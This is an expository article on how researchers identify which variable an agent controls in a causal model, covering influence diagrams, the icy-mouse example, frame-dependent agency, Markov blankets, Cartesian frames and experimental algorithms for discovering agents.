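# Identifying which variable an agent controls in a model of its environment

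## Decision variables, causal models and the meanings of control

To model an agent, whether an animal, a firm or a piece of software, researchers write down a set of variables and state how each depends on the others. At least one variable must represent what the agent does, and the rest represent its surroundings, including the things it affects and the things it wants. Identifying the variable an agent controls means working out which of them represents what it does. Modellers often simply stipulate that one variable is the agent's choice. This does little harm when the agent is a chess player, but the right variable is much less clear for a system that its makers keep retraining, or for a program whose model of the world contains a copy of the program. Picking the wrong variable leads to wrong conclusions about what the agent will try to bring about.

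*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a minimal example. A mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's position afterwards (X) matches its choice only with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. The variable U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not.

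Of the three variables, the mouse presumably controls its choice. But people would also say that it controls where it goes, whether or not there is ice. And if it can raise its chances of eating by going right, it surely has some control over whether it eats.

### Setting, influencing and holding steady

Part of the difficulty is that the word "control" is ambiguous. In a long post about the concept, tsvibt (2022) reports having no definition of it, only a set of related words. Three senses matter for models of agents, and they pick out different variables.

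To *set* a variable is to choose its value. The mouse sets only D, because X also depends on the ice and U on the location of the cheese.

To *influence* a variable is to change its value, or the probabilities of its values, by setting something that affects it. The mouse influences X, and through X it influences U. Research on the incentives of AI systems mostly uses "control" in this sense. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), for example, an agent has an incentive to control X if it can gain utility by using its decision D to change X. Influence requires a directed path of arrows from D to X. Without one, as *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out, X is the same whatever the agent decides. The mouse would benefit from also choosing where the cheese goes, and in that sense it would value control over the cheese's location. *Understanding Agent Incentives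 using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) nevertheless reserves incentives to control for variables that the agent can influence within the model, because an incentive should help to predict behaviour and nothing the mouse does moves the cheese.

Engineers use "control" in another sense. For them, controlling a variable means *holding it steady* at or near a chosen value despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a very simple controller of this kind. Its output changes at a rate proportional to the gap between the target and the sensed value, and the sensed value is the sum of that output and a randomly varying disturbance. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance and 0.002 with the variable it was holding steady. A controller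 that works well produces this pattern because its output cancels the disturbance almost perfectly and the sensed value hardly moves. But an observer who used correlation with the output to identify the controlled variable would pick the disturbance, which the controller does not affect.

Holding a variable steady is also quite different from setting it. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) discusses the Watt governor, a spinning device that lets more steam into an engine when it slows down and less when it speeds up. The engine's speed must still vary a little with its workload, because the governor adjusts the valve in response to changes in speed. If someone fixed the speed from outside, the governor could no longer match the steam to the load. Effort on a variable also doesn't guarantee much effect on it. In tsvibt's example, a window air conditioner runs in a room whose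 thermostat is set to 90°F. It barely changes the temperature but makes the furnace work noticeably harder.

A thermostat exercises control in all three senses. It sets the heater's output, influences the room's temperature and the fuel bill, and holds the temperature near the number on the dial. The mouse doesn't hold any variable steady. Asking which variable an agent controls primarily means asking which variable it sets. A modeller can then trace the influence of that variable on others.

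### Causal graphs and interventions

Tracing influence requires a causal model. A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, usually with no loops. For the mouse, the graph is D → X → U. *Structural equations* give the value of each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term for everything the model leaves out. In the equation for X, X equals D unless the mouse slips, and the noise term determines whether it slips.

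Structural equations have a direction that ordinary equations lack. Weinberger illustrates this with the gas law, PV = kT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. If the gas is in a rigid container in a heat bath, the container fixes the volume and the bath fixes the temperature, and together these determine the pressure. If it is in a cylinder with a movable piston and an externally fixed pressure, temperature and pressure determine the volume. The law is the same in both cases, but which variable responds depends on what the surroundings hold fixed, and the equation does not specify that.

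A variable that looks like a choice may also be determined by an equation. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes a consumer who lives for two periods and seems to face three decisions: how much to spend now, how much to save, and how much to spend later. Savings are what remains after the first period's spending, and the best plan in the second period is to spend everything left, which leaves only one degree of freedom. The paper still classes spending in each period as a decision, though the second is trivial, and treats savings as a variable that responds to the first.

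An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual causes. The standard notation is the do-operator, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For example, do(X = right) means that someone picks up the mouse and puts it in the right-hand square. In the graph, this deletes every arrow into X and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Conditioning on X = right instead means learning by observation that the mouse ended up on the right. If the mouse chooses its direction by a fair coin toss, an onlooker who finds it on the right should assign probability 0.75 to its having chosen right. If the onlooker put it there, the probability stays at 0.5, because its position then carries no information about its choice.

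The two operations can also give different results for decisions, which matters more. Suppose the mouse can smell where the cheese is and always heads for it. An observer who sees it head left can conclude that the cheese is on the left, so the mouse's chance of eating is 0.75, the chance that it does not slip. If the mouse is instead forced to head left regardless of what it smells, its chance of eating is 0.30, because the cheese is usually on the right. The first number comes from conditioning on D = left and the second from do(D = left). *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) treats this focus on intervention rather than observation as the key difference between causal and associative models.

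### Influence diagrams and the mouse's best choice

An *influence diagram* is a graph of this kind with three types of node. A *decision variable*, drawn as a square, is one whose value an agent chooses. A *chance variable*, drawn as a circle or oval, takes its value from its causes and from chance. A *utility variable*, drawn as a diamond, is something the agent values for its own sake. In the mouse's diagram, D is a square, X a circle and U a diamond. Calling X a chance variable means only that the mouse does not choose it directly; the mouse may still influence it.

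Arrows into a decision variable show what the agent knows when it chooses. A *decision rule* is a function from that information to a choice, or to a probability for each choice, and an agent's *policy* is the collection of its decision rules. Once the policy is fixed, every variable in the diagram has a probability distribution. The agent's *expected utility* is the average value of its utility variable, or of their sum if it has several, under that distribution.

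The original mouse smells nothing, so its decision rule is just a direction. It can get the cheese in two ways, by landing where it meant to and finding cheese there or by slipping and finding cheese on the other side:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

It should go right. The advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which here is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If exactly one of p and q falls below one half, left becomes the better choice. Kenton and colleagues use this in experiments that change how the ice or the cheese behaves.

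The mouse with a nose can use four deterministic rules. Always going right still yields 0.70, and always going left still yields 0.30. Following the smell yields 0.75, and going against it yields 0.25. The nose therefore raises the mouse's best result by 0.05, but only if the mouse uses a rule that lets D vary with the smell.

A decision rule has the same mathematical form as the conditional probabilities that govern a chance variable. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) uses this to turn a decision variable into a chance variable by assigning it a rule. Once every decision variable has a rule, the model is an ordinary probabilistic network. But if the mouse has settled on going right, a record of its movements, however long, looks the same as that of a clockwork toy built to go right. The square that marks D as a decision is therefore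 a further claim about the system, and it needs another kind of evidence.

### From decision analysis to causal games

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, which helps people in business and government structure hard choices. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* dates their invention to the mid-1970s, when they replaced clumsy decision trees. Ronald Howard and James Matheson described them in a book chapter in the early 1980s. Analysts in that setting didn't have to search for the decision variable, because the decision-maker was their client and could tell them what was being decided.

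Koller and Milch extended the diagrams to several agents, first in the 2001 paper and then in a 2003 journal version. In their example, Alice wants a patio with a view of the ocean, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard blocks the view. She decides whether to poison the tree and, later, whether to build the patio. Bob cannot tell that she has poisoned the tree, but he can see it getting sick, and he decides whether to call a tree doctor. That call is Bob's decision variable, and Alice can influence it only by making the tree sick. A diagram with several agents therefore has to record which agent controls each decision variable. Much of the diagrams' original appeal was computational. For a row of landowners who each choose what to build along a new road, the diagram grows in proportion to the number of landowners, while the equivalent game tree grows exponentially.

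The arrows between chance variables in these diagrams need not be causal, as long as they capture the probabilities correctly. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops *causal games*, in which all arrows must be read causally. A modeller can then ask what would happen under an intervention on any variable and, if the game also has structural equations, what would have happened had something gone differently. Hammond and colleagues also add variables for the decision rules themselves, to show how an agent's policy depends on the rest of the game. Benthall and Lujan have since added explicit limits on what an agent can choose, and inputs that have no probability distribution until the modeller connects them to something.

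### What counts as an agent, and who is asking

If the square that marks a decision variable is a claim about the system, something about the system must make that claim true. Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A mouse that learned that the cheese had moved to the left would start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

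None of this requires a choice to be uncaused. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, ask only that an agent have options among the variables of the model, that its behaviour have consequences, and that those consequences drive the behaviour. Others may be able to predict the choice. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Dennett takes a similar view of people, arguing that causation and control are different, and that the self-control worth wanting is compatible with determinism and does not depend on absolute unpredictability.

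Either an outside modeller or the agent itself can ask which variable the agent controls. The modeller might be a scientist studying a mouse or an engineer studying a trained network. They want to know which nodes in the causal graph to draw as squares, which mark decisions, and they can collect records, run experiments and redraw the graph. The agent has a model of the world that includes itself. It can take for granted that it is choosing, but it needs to know which variable in the model its choice will fix and what else will change as a result.

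Evidence that helps a modeller predict an agent's choice can be useless to the agent making it. Suppose the mouse has gone right on all of a thousand occasions. The scientist can reasonably treat D = right as certain and predict cheese with probability 0.70. If the mouse also treats it as certain while still deciding, it cannot work out the value of going left by conditioning, because a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. The mouse needs that value to have any reason for going right, and it can still use do(D = left), which gives a 0.30 probability of cheese.

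## Choosing the variables and drawing the agent's boundary

The mouse example came with its three variables already chosen. Someone modelling a real system has to choose the variables first, and that choice can affect which of them turns out to be a decision. Kenton and colleagues' method for finding decisions starts from a given list of variables, but they offer some advice on drawing up the list. Each variable should be relevant to the question, either because an agent might use it to influence something or because an agent might value it. For a system that recommends content, the items it selects and its users' preferences are good candidates. The remaining conditions are more technical, and the mouse example shows what goes wrong without them.

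### Conditions on the variables

A variable's causal relations to other variables are well-defined only if the modeller knows how to measure it and how to set it. For example, a variable that is 1 if the mouse is in either end square and 0 if it is in the middle is easy to measure, but setting it to 1 is ambiguous. An experimenter could put the mouse in the right-hand square, where it finds cheese with probability 0.9, or in the left-hand square, where the probability is 0.1. The variable has no definite effect on whether the mouse eats until the modeller specifies which square. The modeller must also know how to measure and set the way each variable responds to its causes. For instance, nobody can check whether the mouse would adapt to more slippery ice without knowing what making the ice more slippery would involve.

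A variable's values must also be exhaustive, meaning that they cover every possible outcome. Suppose the mouse's position has only the values left and right, but on one trial in ten the mouse digs in its claws and stays in the middle. Neither value describes those trials. A modeller who discards them will predict that a mouse heading right eats with probability 0.70, when the true figure is 0.63.

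The values must also be mutually exclusive. If the possible positions were "on the right" and "on the ice", a mouse on an icy right-hand square would have both values at once. The probabilities could then add up to more than one, and an equation that takes the mouse's position as input would have two values for it.

Finally, variables should be logically independent, meaning that no value of one should rule out a value of another by definition. Suppose the modeller adds a variable for the cheese's location and defines "getting the cheese" as being in the same square as it. Then, by definition, the mouse gets the cheese whenever both are on the right. Finding out what causes what requires holding some variables fixed while varying others, and here some of the combinations are impossible. The arrows into "getting the cheese" would look causal but would only reflect the definition. Changing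 the variable to whether the mouse *eats* the cheese solves the problem, since the mouse could be in the same square as the cheese and still not eat it, for example if someone snatched it away.

### One thermometer, three models

More than one list of variables can meet these conditions for the same system. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint (B) for a thermometer. The blueprint affects the thermometer that gets built (T), which affects whether its reading is correct (C). Three modellers each include different variables, and each looks for the decision by asking which variable would adapt if the world responded differently. The next section sets out this test formally.

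| Variables in the model | Decision | Valued for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| B, T and C | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| T and C | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| B and T | Blueprint | Thermometer |

When the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision. The designer would draw a different one if the thermometer's builders read blueprints by another convention, or if everyone measured temperature on another scale.

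If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. This is consistent with the model that includes the blueprint, because "how the thermometer responds to its causes" means something different in each. When the blueprint is included, the phrase refers to the process that turns blueprints into thermometers, which a new temperature scale doesn't change. A new scale does change how likely each kind of thermometer is to appear, and that is what the phrase refers to when the blueprint is left out.

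If the model leaves out the correct reading, the blueprint is again the decision, and the designer appears to value the thermometer for its own sake. In general, when a modeller leaves out a decision variable, the variables it directly affects are labelled as decisions instead, and when a modeller leaves out a utility variable, its direct causes are labelled as utilities.

All three models are accurate about the variables they include, but the two smaller ones can mislead. If the model omits the blueprint, a reader might conclude that the instrument itself decides something. If it omits the reading, a reader might conclude that the designer is attached to one kind of thermometer and would keep producing it after a switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The full model correctly predicts that the designer would produce a new blueprint after the switch.

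### The argument that agency depends on a frame

Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a *frame*, and say that what counts as a decision depends on it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this to agency as a whole in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. Their definition, taken largely from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, requires an agent to have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer can say whether a system has each property only after making a commitment that the system itself does not dictate. They call the set of these four commitments a frame.

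The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of how the person acts and senses, or as one of the things around them. Their action is what the tip does if the stick is part of them, and what the hand does otherwise. The best place for the boundary may also change over time. Gupta (2024) suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can evolve as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment.

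*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that where we draw the boundary between agent and environment affects central quantities in reinforcement learning, which trains systems through reward. In the paper's main example, a program learns to play video games from images of the screen, and programmers shrink the images before a neural network processes them. The shrinking can count as part of the environment, so that the agent receives small images, or as part of the agent, so that it receives large images and discards detail. The program behaves identically in both cases. But the best possible policy for an agent that receives the large images may use details that the small ones lack, so the optimal policy can depend on where we draw the boundary.

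A mouse with a blocked nose has the same problem, because the smell of the cheese reaches its nostrils but not its brain. If the boundary is at the nostrils, the smell is one of the agent's observations, and the optimal policy is to follow it, which yields cheese with probability 0.75. If the boundary is at the brain, the optimal policy is to go right, which yields cheese with probability 0.70. A modeller could also count the ice's future behaviour among the agent's observations, so that the agent knows in advance whether it will slip. The optimal policy would then never fail. Jiang discusses a similarly extreme boundary for simulated environments, where the agent observes the state of the random number generator, which makes the environment deterministic.

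In every case, the actual mouse goes right and gets the cheese 70% of the time. Jiang points out that the average reward from any given policy, measured from the usual starting conditions, does not depend on the boundary. The boundary does affect which policy is best, and it affects the expected reward from a particular state onwards, even under a given policy, because it determines what the states are.

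The *Bellman error*, which many learning algorithms try to reduce, also depends on the boundary. It is the gap between an estimate of future reward and the improved estimate that comes from looking one step ahead. In Jiang's simplest case, a learner faces two equally likely situations with only one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The learner can't tell the situations apart and estimates 0.5. If the boundary is drawn so that the agent's observations include the difference between the situations, the estimate is wrong by 0.5 every time. If they don't include it, there is a single situation with a random reward that averages 0.5, and the error is zero. A standard theorem guarantees the learner an average reward of at least −0.5 when the observations include the difference and at least 0.5 when they don't. The learner's actual average is 0.5 in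 both cases, because it has only one action.

The boundary matters in practice when one agent learns by imitating another. Jiang constructs a task that ends in one of two states, each requiring a different final action. An expert that can tell the states apart always earns the full reward, so it has no reason to act well before the final step. A learner that can't tell them apart must guess, and its chance of guessing correctly depends on how it acted earlier. Demonstrations that are optimal for the expert can therefore be completely useless to the learner.

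The second property in the definition is being the source of one's actions. Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings, which starts its own movement, with a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball, whose movement starts with the ball and its operator. To draw this distinction in a causal model, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' test, whose results depend on which variables the model includes. For example, an existing thermostat is not an agent by this test, because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because they would have designed it differently for such a heater.

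Abel and colleagues argue that an observer can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always chooses 20° might have the goal of choosing 20°, and a rock might have the goal of rolling downhill. The observer therefore needs some principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.

Adaptation raises a similar problem. A policy that assigns a fixed action to each input adapts in the sense that its output varies with its input. But it always does the same thing in the same circumstances, so in another sense it doesn't adapt. Abel and colleagues conclude that the observer must first decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

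### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues repeatedly describe these commitments as arbitrary, which seems too strong. They mostly claim that at least two plausible frames give different answers. This establishes that a statement about agency is incomplete without a frame, but not that all frames are equally good. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference. Passengers and people on the platform assign it different speeds, but neither group can choose its number freely, and a simple rule converts one speed into the other.

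One way to rank frames is by how useful they are for prediction. Abel and colleagues mention this as a possibility and trace it to Dennett's *intentional stance*, the view that treating something as an agent is justified when it is useful to do so. By this standard, there is no reason to say that the broken thermostat wants to choose 20°, because this predicts nothing beyond what "it is stuck at 20°" already predicts. Attributing a goal to a working thermostat is justified, because it helps predict what will happen when someone opens a window. The thermometer models can also be partly ranked. The model with all three variables can be used to answer every question that the smaller ones can, and it also explains why a change of scale leads to a new blueprint. Its only disadvantage is the extra variable. Neither of the smaller models ranks above the other, because each includes something that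 the other leaves out.

Choosing a frame is harder when different frames are good at different things. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) describes how four disciplines would model a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food.

- Control theorists treat it as a network of feedback loops. Each tube's density moves towards a set level and evens out with its neighbours, so the mould recovers from familiar disturbances without any memory.
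- Developmental biologists treat its regions as small goal-seeking units, and expect it to adapt to disturbances that it has never met.
- Computer scientists see a physical process that approximates an optimisation algorithm, and estimate how its solution time grows with the size of the maze.
- Cognitive scientists would probably deny that it is an agent, and expect it not to learn better strategies from experience.

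Hallgren holds that each approach predicts well in some contexts and none is simply wrong, and concludes that modelling something as an agent is a way of compressing its behaviour for a particular purpose rather than a discovery of its inherent properties. The example doesn't fully support the second half of this conclusion. If the goal-seeking model predicts better than the feedback model when researchers introduce a new obstacle, that is because of something about the mould. The observer chooses the question, and perhaps how much complexity to tolerate in the answer. Once these are fixed, evidence can favour one approach over another.

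The comparison with trains also shows that Abel and colleagues' account lacks a rule for converting between frames. They present their argument as purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of frames to future work. But researchers already have formal tools for describing an agent's boundary, and one of these tools includes such rules.

### Markov blankets

The *Markov blanket* of a variable in a causal graph consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Someone who knows the values of everything in the blanket can learn nothing more about the variable from the rest of the graph. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used blankets to define the boundaries of living things. In their work, the blanket has a sensory part, through which the outside affects the inside, and an active part, through which the inside affects the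 outside.

In a more detailed model of the mouse, the cheese's location affects the mouse's smell receptors, which affect its brain, which affects its choice of direction, which affects its position. Its position and the cheese's location together determine whether it eats. The Markov blanket around the brain is an appealing boundary because it consists of the smell receptors and the chosen direction, which a modeller would want as the agent's observation and action.

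Having a Markov blanket cannot be what makes something an agent, because every variable in a causal graph has one. So does every group of variables, including those that describe a rock or half a rock. For example, the blanket around the mouse's position consists of the mouse's chosen direction, the cheese's location and whether the mouse eats. The position responds to the direction and affects the eating, so it has something like a sensory side and an active side, but nobody would call it an agent.

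Defenders of blankets can add further conditions, for example that the blanket must persist over time or that the inside must carry information about the outside. These conditions rule out many candidates, but the modeller is then identifying agents mostly by the conditions rather than by the blanket. Blankets also depend on the choice of variables. If the modeller merges the receptors and the brain into one variable, the blanket's sensory side becomes the location of the cheese. Blankets are more useful once the modeller has decided what is inside the boundary, because they then identify everything through which the inside and outside interact.

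### Cartesian frames

A *Cartesian frame* starts from the agent's options rather than from a causal graph. Scott Garrabrant developed the idea and gives the basic definitions in a set of slides, *Cartesian Frames* (2020). A Cartesian frame is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of options the agent can choose from and E is the set of states the environment might be in. The dot is a function that combines an option *a* and a state *e* into a possible world *a·e*, a description of how everything turns out.

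A frame is easiest to write as a table with the agent's options as rows and the environment's states as columns. In Garrabrant's example, an agent either takes an umbrella or doesn't, and the weather is either rainy or sunny. The four possible worlds are labeled in the table by their initials, with *n* for no umbrella.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | ur | us |
| **No umbrella** | nr | ns |

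A set of worlds corresponds to a fact that is either true or false. For example, {ur, us} is the fact that the agent has an umbrella. Garrabrant defines three things that an agent may be able to do with such a set:

- A set is *ensurable* if at least one row lies entirely inside it. The agent can then make the fact true whatever the environment does.
- A set is *preventable* if at least one row lies entirely outside it. The agent can then make the fact false whatever the environment does.
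- A set is *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.

Having an umbrella is controllable because the top row lies inside {ur, us} and the bottom row lies outside it. Not having one is controllable for the same reason. Rain, {ur, nr}, is neither ensurable nor preventable because each row has one world inside the set and one outside. Staying dry, {ur, us, ns}, is ensurable because the agent can take the umbrella. It isn't preventable because the weather may be sunny even if the agent leaves the umbrella at home. Seven sets are ensurable, and only two are controllable.

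If the agent can see the weather before choosing, it gains two options, taking the umbrella only if it rains and taking it only if it is sunny. The table now has four rows, and two more sets become controllable. One of them is {ur, ns}, the fact that the agent has an umbrella exactly when it is raining.

The agent can now also *observe* the weather, in a special sense. An agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it has a third that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. Garrabrant proves that no fact is both observable and controllable, as long as the environment has at least one state. If the agent can observe a fact, its choice does not affect whether the fact is true, so it cannot have one option that ensures the fact and another that prevents it.

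This definition of control is strict. Garrabrant adds a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so that every row contains the same meteor world. The agent then can't prevent any set that includes this world or ensure any set that excludes it, so no set is controllable. It can still ensure that, if there is no meteor, it has an umbrella. If the modeller assumes there won't be a meteor and deletes the column, everything that was controllable before becomes controllable again.

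### Moving the boundary

The tables make it possible to work out exactly what changes when the boundary moves. Suppose that the agent who sees the weather is really a couple who share an umbrella. One of them, Ann, decides whether to take it on rainy days, and her partner decides on sunny days. Together they have the four options above and can control four facts. If the modeller draws the boundary around Ann alone, her partner's choice becomes part of the environment:

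| | Rain | Sun, partner takes it | Sun, partner leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann takes it if it rains** | ur | us | ns |
| **Ann leaves it if it rains** | nr | us | ns |

Both rows now contain the worlds us and ns. An ensurable set must include both worlds and a preventable set must exclude both, so no set can be controllable. Whether the couple have the umbrella was controllable for the two of them together, but it is not controllable for Ann or her partner alone, even though nothing about the couple or the weather has changed. Ann can still ensure that they have it if it rains.

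Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, define this move in general and call it *externalizing*. The opposite move, *internalizing*, transfers part of the environment into the agent. It is relevant to when to treat several agents as one, which a later section discusses. Abel and colleagues' argument lacked conversion rules like these. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the two extremes. If everything belongs to the environment, the agent has only one option and controls nothing. If everything belongs to the agent, it controls every fact that is neither inevitable nor impossible.

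The modeller can also change how much detail the worlds contain. Garrabrant and colleagues do this with a function that maps each detailed world to a coarser one. Suppose the modeller only cares whether the agent gets wet. Then nr becomes "wet", and the other three worlds become "dry". The top row of the original table becomes dry, dry, and the bottom row becomes wet, dry. The agent can ensure that it stays dry, but it no longer controls anything, because the coarser worlds leave out the umbrella.

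When the version in which the agent sees the weather is coarsened, taking the umbrella only if it rains has the same outcomes as always taking it, and taking it only if it is sunny has the same outcomes as never taking it. Garrabrant and colleagues treat options with identical outcomes as the same option, so the four rows collapse into two, and the table is the same as the coarsened table for an agent that can't see the weather. An agent that only wants to stay dry, and doesn't mind carrying an umbrella, gains nothing from seeing the weather. What an agent can control therefore depends on where the modeller draws the agent's boundary and which differences between worlds the modeller records, and these two choices interact.

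Cartesian frames can be a poor guide to influence because they contain no probabilities, though Garrabrant and colleagues suggest adding them. The mouse on the ice does not control its position, because it may slip and so cannot ensure that it ends up on the right. This would be true even if it slipped only once in a million attempts. If the worlds also record which direction the mouse chose, that direction is controllable. In this example, at least, Garrabrant's notion of control picks out the variable that the mouse sets and omits those that it only influences.

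The framework also assumes that the agent can choose freely among its options. A modeller who writes down a table has already decided who the agent is and what it can do. In a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah cautioned readers not to expect a result that could be used to find agents inside a neural network. The definitions apply equally well to a table whose rows are the possible positions of a rock. To rule out the rock as an agent, a modeller needs evidence about how the system would respond if its options led to different outcomes.

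## Testing for decision variables by changing how the world responds

Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding decisions collects this evidence through experiments. An experimenter changes how the world responds to a system's actions, gives the system a chance to learn about the change, and checks whether it acts differently. The procedure takes a list of variables and the experimental results, and returns an influence diagram that marks the decisions, the utilities and the agents they belong to.

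### Mechanism variables

The procedure gives each ordinary, or *object-level*, variable a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the object-level variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position, X, is the ice, which sets p, the probability that the mouse ends up where it meant to go. The mechanism for eating, U, is where the cheese is placed, which sets q. The mechanism for the mouse's choice, D, is its decision rule.

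A *mechanised causal graph* shows all six variables. Each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable and may also have arrows to other mechanisms. An arrow from the ice to the decision rule means the mouse would use a different rule if the ice behaved differently.

Suppose the mouse is in the same situation every day and learns only from previous days. A *mechanism intervention* is a lasting change, such as putting the cheese mostly on the left from now on. The mouse can learn this and start going left. An *object-level intervention* happens on a single day, after the mouse has finished learning. If someone moves the mouse to the left-hand square, its decision rule stays the same because it had no warning. Hammond and colleagues call these pre-policy and post-policy interventions. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of a Mr Jones who runs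 a sprinkler to keep his grass green. If someone replaces the grass with a type that needs less water, he can learn to water it less. He can't adapt his policy to a one-off change in the grass that happens after he has chosen that policy.

An arrow between mechanisms can stand for a chain of ordinary causes, as Kenton and colleagues show in a case with two rounds. A gambler picks a slot machine, sees what it pays, and picks again. The machines' odds affect the first payout, which affects the rule the gambler uses for the second pick. If the modeller leaves the first pick and payout out of the graph, this chain becomes a direct arrow from the first round's odds to the second round's rule. The modeller then merges the two rounds' odds into one variable and the two rules into another. Setting a merged variable means setting it in both rounds, and measuring it means measuring it in the second.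 The remaining arrow, from the odds to the rule, represents the gambler's learning.

### Algorithm 1: finding the arrows and testing them

Algorithm 1 starts by finding the arrows. To test whether W directly affects V, the experimenter sets every variable except V, then changes only the value of W. If this changes the distribution of V for any setting of the other variables, there is an arrow from W to V, because the other variables were held fixed. The method works for both ordinary variables and mechanisms, even when mechanisms affect each other in a loop, as they can when two agents adapt to each other.

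The algorithm returns an error if the experiments reveal an arrow from an ordinary variable to a mechanism, or if a variable has more than one mechanism. The modeller then has to choose the variables again.

An arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule shows that the mouse adapts to the ice. It doesn't show whether the mouse cares where it lands or only whether it eats. Algorithm 1 therefore puts each arrow between mechanisms through two more tests. For an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, they are:

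- **The own-sake test.** The experimenter stops everything that W directly affects from responding to W. The mechanism of V must still respond to changes in the mechanism of W.
- **The purpose test.** The experimenter stops everything that V directly affects from responding to V. The mechanism of V must now ignore changes in the mechanism of W.

An arrow that passes both tests is a *terminal edge*. It shows that V adapts to W because of what V brings about, and that W matters in itself, not only as a step towards something else.

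The experimenter has to make these cuts through mechanism interventions so that an agent can learn about them. For example, to stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it eats, the experimenter could feed it with the same probability wherever it lands, every day of the experiment.

### The mouse experiments

Four experiments show how this works for the mouse. The table gives the mouse's chance of eating if it goes right and if it goes left, before and after each change.

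| Change | Right / left before | Right / left after | Mouse's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese moves: q from 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.70 | Switches to left |
| Ice changes: p from 0.75 to 0.25 | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.70 | Switches to left |
| Ice changes, but the mouse eats half the time wherever it lands | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | Stays the same |
| Cheese moves, but someone always carries the mouse to the right-hand square | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.10 | Stays the same |

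The mouse's rule responds to the cheese and the ice, so each has an arrow to it. There are no other arrows between mechanisms. For instance, teaching the mouse a new rule doesn't affect the ice.

The arrow from the ice fails the own-sake test. Once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it eats, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it only cared about its position as a way of getting cheese. The arrow from the cheese passes this test automatically, because eating has no effects in the model to cut. It also passes the purpose test, because when the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, moving the cheese greatly changes how often the mouse eats but doesn't change its rule. The arrow from the cheese is therefore the only terminal edge.

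The changes have to be large enough. If p falls only from 0.75 to 0.6, the mouse eats with probability 0.58 if it goes right and 0.42 if it goes left, so it keeps going right. An experimenter who tried only this change would wrongly conclude that the ice has no arrow to the rule.

The experimenter must also measure the mouse's rule, not just how often it goes each way. A mouse that smells the cheese and heads for it goes right on 90% of days when q is 0.9 and on 10% when q is 0.1, but it follows the same rule in both cases. In a model where the mouse observes the cheese's location, there is no arrow from the odds of each location to the mouse's rule. The mouse still adapts to the ice. If p falls to 0.25, its best rule is to head away from the smell, which gets it the cheese with probability 0.75.

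### Algorithm 2: labelling decisions, utilities and agents

Algorithm 2 uses the terminal edges to label the ordinary variables. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects their mechanisms, whichever way the edges point.

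In the mouse example, the terminal edge runs from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. D is therefore a decision, U is a utility, and both belong to one agent. X is a chance variable, although the mouse adapts to X's mechanism. Removing the mechanisms leaves the influence diagram that the example started with. If a system has no terminal edges, the algorithm finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal graph.

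### Algorithm 3 and strategic relevance

Given an influence diagram, Algorithm 3 works out which arrows between mechanisms to expect. It uses *strategic relevance*, a concept from Koller and Milch. In their patio example, Bob's decision rule is strategically relevant to Alice's if a change in his rule could make a different rule best for her. Kenton and colleagues also apply the concept to the mechanisms of chance and utility variables.

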